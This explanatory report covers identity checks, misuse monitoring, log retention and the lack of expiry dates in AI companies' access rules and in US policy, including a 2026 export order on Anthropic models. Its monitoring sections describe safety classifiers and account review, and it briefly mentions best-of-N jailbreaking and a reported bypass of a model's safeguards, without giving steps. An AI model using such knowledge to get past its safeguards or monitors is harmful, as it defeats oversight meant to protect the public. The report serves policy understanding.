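# Time-limited identity checks and monitoring for access to general-purpose AI

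## What are identity checks and monitoring duties for AI?

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. The companies that run these models have begun to verify the identity of some users, and they monitor what users do. Identity verification confirms that an account belongs to a specific person or organisation, usually with an ID document and a live selfie. In monitoring, software or people examine prompts, outputs and account behaviour for signs of misuse, such as preparing a cyberattack or planning violence. A company can adopt either practice voluntarily. The practice becomes a duty when a law requires it, and lawmakers can also decide how long that duty lasts.

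### How people reach a model

Most people use a model through an app or website, where they sign in to an account with the provider. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send prompts to the model and receive its answers. One API account may support a product with thousands of users whom the AI company never deals with. Businesses can also buy access from a cloud company that resells the model. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's page on its most capable systems, lists all of these routes for Claude Fable 5.2, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the resellers.

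On all these routes, the model runs on computers that the provider or a reseller controls. That company can therefore demand a passport before giving access, keep a copy of what the model wrote, and cut a customer off.

An open-weight model removes that control. Anyone can download its weights, the mathematical parameters that turn an input into an output. People can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the weights after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can alter and redistribute these models without limit. A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers can still check its customers, but anyone who objects can download the same model and run it elsewhere.

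### An identity check, step by step

*Identity Proofing Overview*, a standard account from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides identity checks into three steps. Resolution means collecting enough evidence to single out one real person. Validation means establishing that the evidence is genuine. Verification means establishing that the applicant is the person to whom the evidence was issued. AI companies use "verification" to mean the whole process.

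An identity check begins with the user photographing a document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and excludes photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. The images go to Persona, a contractor, which holds them on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic can view them there, for instance to decide an appeal, but says it keeps no copy. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* has much the same document rules, but also limits each person to verifying one account or organisation.

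Under the NIST standard, software or a trained examiner then checks that the document is authentic by looking at its format, its security features and any sign of tampering. The name, date of birth and other details must also match those held by an authoritative source, such as the state motor-vehicle department that issued a driving licence.

The selfie is needed because someone could present another person's genuine passport. The contractor's software first tests for liveness by looking for signs that the camera is seeing a living face rather than a photograph or a recording. It then compares that face with the portrait on the document. Persona sells both tests as one product.

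By this stage the company knows, with some level of confidence, who the applicant is. Whether to serve that person is a separate decision, which NIST expressly leaves outside its guidelines. According to the security outlet Risky Business, Persona also offers searches of sanctions lists, global watchlists and registers of politically exposed persons (people whose public office makes them a higher corruption risk). Each client picks the services it wants, so a company that requires a selfie check may not check sanctions lists. OpenAI provides for "compliance or risk screening" when it verifies a business. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban.

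OpenAI may then approve a business, turn it down or ask for more information. Its staff cannot manually override a result, but an applicant who fails keeps their existing access. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form. Some OpenAI models and features require a separate approval even after an applicant passes. Both companies also run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that ordinary accounts do not get.

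A know-your-customer (KYC) duty, first used in banking, obliges a provider to identify its customers and assess the risk they pose. When OpenAI first announced ID checks for organisations, *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, from the research firm Forrester, placed the move in the same trend as KYC and anti-money-laundering compliance. The comparison is useful as long as one remembers both parts of the duty. A passport and a selfie are enough to identify a customer, but assessing risk requires screening and some knowledge of what the customer goes on to do.

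### Proving one fact instead of an identity

Many rules can be applied without knowing a user's name. To keep children out, a provider needs to know only whether a user is over 18, and to exclude certain nationals, only the user's citizenship.

A provider can check a user's age while receiving little information about them. When Anthropic suspects that a Claude user is a minor, it sends them to Yoti, an age-verification company. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* lets the user choose a selfie from which software estimates their age, a photo of an ID, or an "over 18" confirmation from Yoti's own app. Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked the age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. OpenAI learns somewhat more because, under its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona examines the ID or selfie and passes on a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. OpenAI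 also estimates ages without any document, using signals such as the general topics a user talks about and the times of day they use ChatGPT, which is closer to monitoring than to an identity check.

Nationality is harder to check because a selfie can't reveal it, so the user has to produce a document. But the contractor could read the passport and report only a yes or no. Anonymous credentials would protect privacy even more, because they prove digitally that the holder meets a condition without revealing who the holder is.

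A yes-or-no answer about age cannot connect one account with another. A provider that knows only that two users are adults cannot tell whether the second is the first returning after a ban. Forrester expected that OpenAI would want real identities partly to match them to harmful prompts and answers that had slipped past the model's safeguards, which it could not do with only proof of age.

### Monitoring, step by step

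Monitoring starts while the model is answering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, versions of Claude that the company has prompted or trained to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once alongside a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. OpenAI also uses classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

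A single prompt is often weak evidence of misuse, so the next stage looks at the account. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose an influence operation whose separate requests all look harmless. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, does its own monitoring. *Abuse monitoring* describes a Microsoft system that scores customers on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, such as repeated attempts to bypass the safeguards. By default, an AI model reviews a sample of the flagged material, and employees may step in if that review is unavailable or not confident enough. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to be exempt from human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

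At OpenAI, trained staff assess whatever automated systems flag. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), they consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because the systems may detect a signal but miss the user's intent.

Identity checks and monitoring depend on logs. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had an agreement that nothing would be stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the change by citing attacks that show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker submits hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group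 of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

The retention period, which is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it, is much longer once the software has flagged something. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows chats flagged as violations to be kept for up to two years and their classifier safety scores for up to seven.

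The consequences for the user vary. Microsoft emails the customer and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists measures ranging from warnings to restrictions to closing the account, and users can appeal. After a ban, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, which is easier when it knows who they are.

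Usage reporting means passing information about users or their activity to an authority, case by case or in aggregate. OpenAI does this in a few cases. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that the company also reports users to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation, when apparent child sexual abuse material is involved.

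### Company policy and legal duty

The procedures above come from company documents, which a company can rewrite when it likes. Anthropic's 30-day rule, for example, took effect on 9 June 2026. By 2 September, after complaints from businesses that could not store confidential material on those terms, Anthropic had offered eligible customers a temporary return to zero retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company had also announced a replacement system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. No legislature voted on the rule or on its relaxation. A legal duty is slower to change, and a company cannot waive it because customers object.

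In practice, legal duties and company rules overlap. Anthropic's own terms set a minimum age of 18 for Claude. New laws in some US states also require app stores to verify users' ages and share the results with app developers, and Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* confirms that the company uses this information to enforce its own limit. Repealing the state laws could cut off the information from the app stores, but the age limit would stay. Anthropic says it checks identities to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with legal obligations. The first two reasons would remain if the legal obligations were repealed.

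### What can expire

An expiry date can apply to the legal duty to check identity or monitor use, to a user's verified status, or to stored records such as ID images, conversation logs and safety scores. Verified status is a mark on an account that gives its holder access without a new check.

The usual way to put a time limit on the duty is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause requires someone to evaluate the rule by a set date, but leaves it in force if lawmakers do nothing. The two often appear together. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) describes the combination as an "early warning system" against laws that do not work or that do unexpected harm, and counts artificial intelligence among the fields where technology moves too fast for lawmakers to settle the rules for good. It also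 discusses "monitoring clauses", which require the collection of data on how a law is working, not the monitoring of users.

The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes specific sunset provisions, which are written into a single statute, from general sunset laws. Molloy and colleagues describe a broad version in Australia, where the Legislation Act 2003 makes legislative instruments expire after ten years unless they are exempt or the government defers the date.

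None of this affects the other two kinds of expiry, as ChatGPT's age check shows. Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, but the account remains verified and OpenAI stops estimating its holder's age. If a law had required the check and then lapsed a month later, the account would still count as verified, and OpenAI could still hold the date of birth that Persona had sent it. If instead the law stayed in force and verified status expired every year, the user would have to go back to Persona each time with a passport or a selfie, which would create a new record.

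Companies can keep monitoring records for much more than a month after a monitoring duty ends. If a law that required monitoring ended in December 2028, Anthropic could, under its present retention periods, keep a safety score from the law's final day until December 2035. Lawmakers who want the records deleted when the duty ends would have to write a deletion date into the law.

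## Who must already identify themselves to use AI, and do the rules expire?

Most people can use ChatGPT or Claude without showing an ID. The exceptions are developers who want certain OpenAI models or features, security professionals who want a model to refuse fewer of their requests, and some ordinary users whose accounts have raised a concern. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these rules themselves. The rules set no end date for the checks or for a user's approval, although approval can end in other ways. In the United States, a Senate bill would require age checks by law. As introduced, it had no end date either.

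### OpenAI's checks on developers

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organisations might need to verify an ID before using some of its future models through the API. According to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*, the ID had to come from a country where OpenAI offers its API, one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations would not be eligible. OpenAI's stated reason was that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies.

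Techzine named two likely targets. One was groups allegedly based in North Korea, whose malicious use of its models OpenAI had already reported on. The other was a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. OpenAI had reportedly investigated whether that group extracted large amounts of data through the API in late 2024, possibly to train models.

OpenAI's 90-day rule limited how often one person could verify a new organisation, but it didn't make existing verifications expire. The limit made it harder for a banned developer to register another company with the same passport soon after. By October 2026 the rules no longer included the 90-day period. OpenAI now lets each person verify one account or organisation and warns that attempting more may lead to blocked access. In 2025 a consultant who had verified one client's organisation could verify another client's three months later. The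 present rule sets no date after which the consultant could verify another.

OpenAI has also widened its check, and may now ask for business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes. For business verification, the applicant supplies the organisation's legal name, address and sometimes a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. Advertisers need only this check. For identity verification, an applicant's ID must be valid on the day of the check, but the rules do not end the verification when the ID later expires.

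People who only chat may also have to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company occasionally asks users for a government ID to make sure they are eligible for its services, and that it makes no exceptions.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

A defender testing a company's network and an intruder breaking into it may type the same request into an AI model, which makes it hard to design safeguards that block only the intruder. OpenAI has responded with a programme that gives vetted users fewer refusals. It launched the programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak.

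OpenAI offers two tiers above standard access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as analysing malware, responding to a break-in or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red also covers advanced security assessments authorised by the system's owner and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Customers with Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they need Red to get fewer from GPT-6.2 Astra. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires Red and then a separate approval. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but OpenAI reserves Red for organisations, with a few exceptions.

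An applicant may have to describe the organisation, its security skills and its planned work. OpenAI weighs these along with the applicant's identity, the risks, and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. For individuals, identity verification consists of a government ID check through Persona, further know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

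A one-time ID check cannot show who uses the account later, so someone who steals a verified researcher's password would get the researcher's access. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have therefore had to log in with any compatible hardware security key. This device stores a secret that an attacker cannot easily copy or obtain through a fake login page. Biometric Update reported that members without a key keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of model access.

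OpenAI also limits what an approved organisation can do with its access. An administrator must enable Daybreak for chosen users or projects, and it then applies only to requests where someone has turned it on. The organisation may not resell Daybreak or build it into a product for its own customers. Otherwise, everyone who used that product could benefit from the organisation's approval.

Approval does not exempt a customer from having its prompts and outputs stored. The customer must ask OpenAI separately for zero data retention. To use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention, a project must first set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. Requests must also come from network addresses that the customer has registered in advance.

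A member can lose verified status even if it has no expiry date. Besides the people who failed to register a key, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the eligibility rules then in force, without promising to readmit them. As of August 2026, an applicant who failed the Daybreak check could not retry or appeal.

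One kind of approval does have an end date, because OpenAI will remove the model it covers, the older specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its API on 1 February 2027. Permission to use that model does not carry over to Daybreak Red, the approval that the newer cyber models require. Customers who hold only the older permission will have to apply again or give up specialised access. For them, the model's retirement incidentally works like a sunset clause, but it does not require anyone to review whether the original check was worth keeping.

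### Anthropic's ID and selfie check

TechRadar reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had started ID checks. Anthropic tells users on its help page that it may ask for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. In June, Anthropic's spokesperson Michael Aciman described the requirement more narrowly. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, quotes or paraphrases him as saying that it applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and who could appeal by showing ID.

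Both accounts can be true if Aciman was describing only the change to the privacy policy, since security professionals also go through an identity check when they apply for extra access. But the published wording is much broader than Aciman's description. It allows checks "in certain circumstances", and CyberInsider noted that the company does not specify which. The checks were still running in late October, when Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported complaints from Russian passport holders who had lost their accounts after a check.

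Anthropic's revised privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026, a month after it was published. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply only to consumer accounts, not to businesses on its Team or Enterprise plans or developers using its platform. The policy now has a category called verification data, which includes the image of an ID, the details printed on it, a photo or video of the user, facial geometry templates (measurements of a face that software can compare with another image), and the result of the check.

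The same revision changed the terms on which Anthropic may give personal data to the authorities. ConductAtlas's side-by-side comparison shows that the earlier policy already let the company answer official requests, assist investigations and disclose data to protect someone's health or safety. The new text names law enforcement and allows disclosure when Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to comply with the law, prevent serious harm to people or property, address fraud or other illegal activity, or enforce its own terms. The clause allows Anthropic to report users but does not require it to. Anthropic decides when the conditions are met, and the clause has no end date.

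Persona must delete the ID images within a time limit set by Anthropic, but Anthropic's help page does not give the number of days. Anthropic's general rule for consumer data is to keep it for as long as reasonably necessary.

The limits on keeping chats are clearer, but they have a large exception. Anthropic removes a deleted conversation from its storage systems within 30 days, unless its software has flagged the conversation. The two-year limit then applies. But Anthropic also reserves the right to keep any chat as the law requires, to resolve a dispute, or "as necessary to combat violations" of its usage policy. The last reason could apply to much of what a monitoring system collects, so users cannot count on deletion within two years.

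### Anthropic's vetting of security users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* resembles Daybreak, but Anthropic asks for more evidence and has published its requirements in more detail. On 6 October 2026 the company replaced a single level of access with three. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a reported vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development and penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with permission. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems, such as power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure for transfers between banks.

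Individuals on a paid plan can apply only for Defense Access, and they go through Anthropic's usual ID check. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number, and attest that it has certain security controls. From 15 December 2026 those controls become stricter even at the lowest tier, which will no longer accept long-lived API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model).

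Red Team applicants must show that they do red-team work. An in-house team at a company can offer, for example, a current security certificate and its testers' professional qualifications, along with confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs at least one year of business registration, two certified testers, and a client reference or redacted report from the past 12 months. The organisation must also attest that it carries out background checks. Up to 75 people can then have access, or 25 in the Specialized tier.

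Anthropic reviews every Specialized application "in collaboration with the US government". The government therefore helps decide who gets the strongest capabilities, even though the programme is formally Anthropic's own. The programme page does not specify what information Anthropic passes to the government during a review.

Anthropic sets no date for rechecking the evidence it requires for entry. A small testing firm without accreditation must provide a client reference, statement of work or test report from the past 12 months to get in, but the rules do not require a newer one the following year. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This may miss a member that follows the policies but changes owner, loses its qualified staff or stops doing security work. A renewal date would catch such changes.

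Anthropic carried existing members over when it introduced the new tiers. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, also from October 2026, said that they did not need to reapply and would keep access to the models they already used on the old terms. The same applied to members of Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic access programme. Anthropic could have used the change to check everyone again. Its decision not to do so spared customers the work but left old decisions in place.

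Anthropic ties access to logging more than OpenAI does. It generally requires data retention for use of the programme so that it can look for cyber misuse, but organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without stored logs. Others will have to wait for the customer-controlled storage that Anthropic has announced. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, which is a more lenient rule than OpenAI's.

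These requirements also apply to customers who buy Claude through another company. A Google Cloud customer who wants this access must link a project to Anthropic's verification portal, accept an additional safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic. The programme also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Amazon's Bedrock does not yet support this, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have a retention exemption.

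### Proposals to make checks a legal duty

Before AI companies began asking developers for passports, policy proposals called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on access to computing power. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in 2023 for a KYC scheme covering the companies that provide the computing power for advanced AI. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Both proposals concern people who rent computers, for instance to train a model, and not people who only type prompts into a finished chatbot.

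Senator Josh Hawley and colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) on 28 October 2025 to make chatbot companies verify their users' ages. The bill has since changed a good deal, but the introduced version shows how a permanent duty can affect the other kinds of expiry.

Under that version, everyone would have needed an account to use a chatbot. The Act would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, when companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts until each user proved their age. They would also have had to check the age of every new user at sign-up. Companies could have accepted a government ID or another reliable method, but not just an entered birth date or a ticked box. They would then have classed each user as an adult or a minor and blocked minors from using AI companions, meaning chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional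 interaction or therapy. Each violation could have cost up to $100,000.

The definition of a chatbot was broad enough to include general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Claude, so adults with no interest in companions would also have had to prove their age. Critics focused on this breadth. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* that the bill could require age checks even for search engines that use AI. Jibran Ludwig of the campaign group Fight for the Future called it "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks". Supporters such as Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation replied that children were already being harmed and that trusting the companies had failed. In the article, neither side's argument depended on how long the duty should last.

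The introduced text had a start date but no sunset or review clause. It did treat verified status as temporary, since companies would have had to review verified accounts "periodically". The bill set no interval for these reviews, so companies could have chosen their own.

The bill set no firm limit on how long companies could keep age data. They could keep it no longer than was reasonably necessary "to verify a user's age or maintain compliance with this Act". Verifying an age takes minutes, but a company that must keep reviewing accounts can argue that it needs proof of its earlier checks for as long as that duty lasts, and the bill gave the duty no end date. A fixed deletion period would have avoided this, with or without a sunset clause.

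The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. On 11 May it reported a replacement text to the full Senate, which placed the bill on its calendar. The replacement narrows the definition of an AI companion to chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship, for example by expressing affection or by presenting themselves as a sentient being or fictional character. It also recognises more ways to establish age, so a company could rely on information from a user's bank or from the account on their phone or computer if the bank or operating-system company had obtained the age from a verified ID. The user would then not have to give the chatbot company an ID, but would still have had to show one to another company.

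Representatives Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee introduced a companion to the GUARD Act in the House. In August 2026, Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee had advanced four rival proposals on children's online safety, covering chatbots among other things. These proposals conflict with a package that the House had already passed and that several senators considered "toothless".

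### Which parts have an end date

Most dates in company rules and the proposed GUARD Act mark the start of an obligation: hardware keys from September 2026, stricter controls from December, and age checks 180 days after enactment. The exception is the removal of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which ends access to the model while the identity check continues. In the table, "none stated" means the programme's rules give no date.

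| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers the check | Monitoring and reporting | End of the duty | End of verified status | End of the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Developers and organisations | A request for certain products, features, models or programmes | OpenAI's usual monitoring, with reports to the police or child-protection bodies in a few cases | None stated | None stated | None stated for ID data |
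| OpenAI Daybreak | Security professionals; organisations only for Red, with a few exceptions | An application for fewer refusals or specialised models | Usual monitoring; zero retention needs a separate arrangement | None stated | No general date; access to GPT-5.5-Cyber through the API ends on 1 February 2027 | None stated for ID data |
| Anthropic ID and selfie check | Some Claude users, including holders of flagged accounts | Certain capabilities, integrity checks, safety or compliance measures | Usual monitoring; the privacy policy permits disclosure to authorities | None stated | None stated | Limit exists for ID images, length not stated; flagged chats up to two years, with exceptions |
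| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals; organisations only for the upper two tiers | An application for fewer blocked requests | Data retention by default; US government takes part in Specialized reviews | None stated | None stated; Anthropic can withdraw access for violations | No programme-wide period stated; 30 days by default for prompts and outputs from the most capable models |
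| GUARD Act as introduced, since replaced | Every user of a covered chatbot | Existing accounts on the effective date; new accounts at sign-up | Age classification; no routine reporting, but the Attorney General could demand documents | None | Periodic review, interval not set | When no longer reasonably necessary; no fixed date |

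## What happened when the US barred foreign nationals from two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless it first obtained a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order had no end date, but Commerce withdrew it 18 days later after negotiating privately with the company.

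### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous uses of that skill. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report published by Dawn, 2026).

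Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a call on 11 June in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix it or withdraw the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, later denied that a phone call was the basis for the order. He told a House committee that the government had evaluated the risks itself (S&P Global, 2026).

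Officials and Anthropic had already disagreed about who could use Mythos. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, the government approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it promptly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. Passport checks would not have settled this dispute, because Anthropic knew who its customers were and the two sides disagreed about which of them to trust.

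Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before providing either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (Bloomberg, carried in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States.

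American users could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so by 10 pm it had taken both models offline worldwide. Older Claude models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was among those who lost access, while it was still testing the new models.

### How access came back

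Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Its main term, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 US institutions regained access, according to Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). A French engineer at a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, but one at an unlisted company still could not. For employees of listed organisations, the government now relied on its trust in the employer instead of each person's nationality. Fable 5 stayed offline.

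On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his third letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic says it promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify them quickly of significant misuse patterns, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The restriction on foreign nationals lasted less than three weeks, but Anthropic set no end date for the resulting promises, and no legislature had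 debated the commitment to usage reporting. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that this is part of a wider shift in which companies become gatekeepers, because they have to monitor users and judge their intentions when governments regulate who may use a model.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked for the limit and that OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

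OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a "short-term step" towards general release "in the coming weeks", without committing to a date, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI has since opened the GPT-5.6 models to the public, and even free ChatGPT users now have access to the smallest, Luna.

OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, as Fortune (2026) noted. That description is fair but incomplete. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic order, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). But by 26 June every AI company had seen what Commerce could do to one that officials thought uncooperative. When a congressman asked in July how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew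 BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Export controls were designed for goods, software and technical information that leave the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Commerce relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

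BIS can impose the second kind of requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that takes effect immediately. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never used one to control access to an AI model.

A person who uses Claude never receives the model, which stays on the provider's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the US House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

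Commerce did have arguments available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how access can transfer some of the technology through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. But the regulations exclude compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct their source code, so it would be odd to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests instead that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could itself count as controlled technology. That might justify blocking such answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

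The order was also much wider than the stated danger. The regulation concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown accepts that the military risk had some factual basis but finds no precedent for requiring licences worldwide on those grounds. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

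On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued the government in Washington. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore produced no ruling on Commerce's argument about remote access, and Commerce can make that argument again.

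### No expiry date and no published test

Although the 2018 Act refers to "interim" controls, Lutnick's first letter set no expiry or review date. It explained how to apply for a licence but gave no conditions for lifting the requirement. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce asking what criteria it would use to rescind the order, on what timeline, and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Their letter suggests that Commerce had not announced any criteria by then.

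The later letters did not fill the gap, as far as press accounts show. On 26 June Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". On 30 June he said that Commerce could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Neither condition has a deadline, so Anthropic and its customers cannot know when the threat of renewed controls will end.

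Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions. In a letter on 3 August, more than a month after the controls ended, five senators were still asking what the criteria were for imposing, narrowing or lifting such restrictions, and how a company could appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

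A published test might have produced a different result. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models on the findings in Amazon's report. Several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, it found, and every model it tested could reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration. If the test had been whether a bypass gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, Fable 5 would probably have passed on Anthropic's evidence. Commerce has not published its own assessment. Kessler told Congress that such assessments are the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers there found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

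### Speed and secrecy or a statutory process

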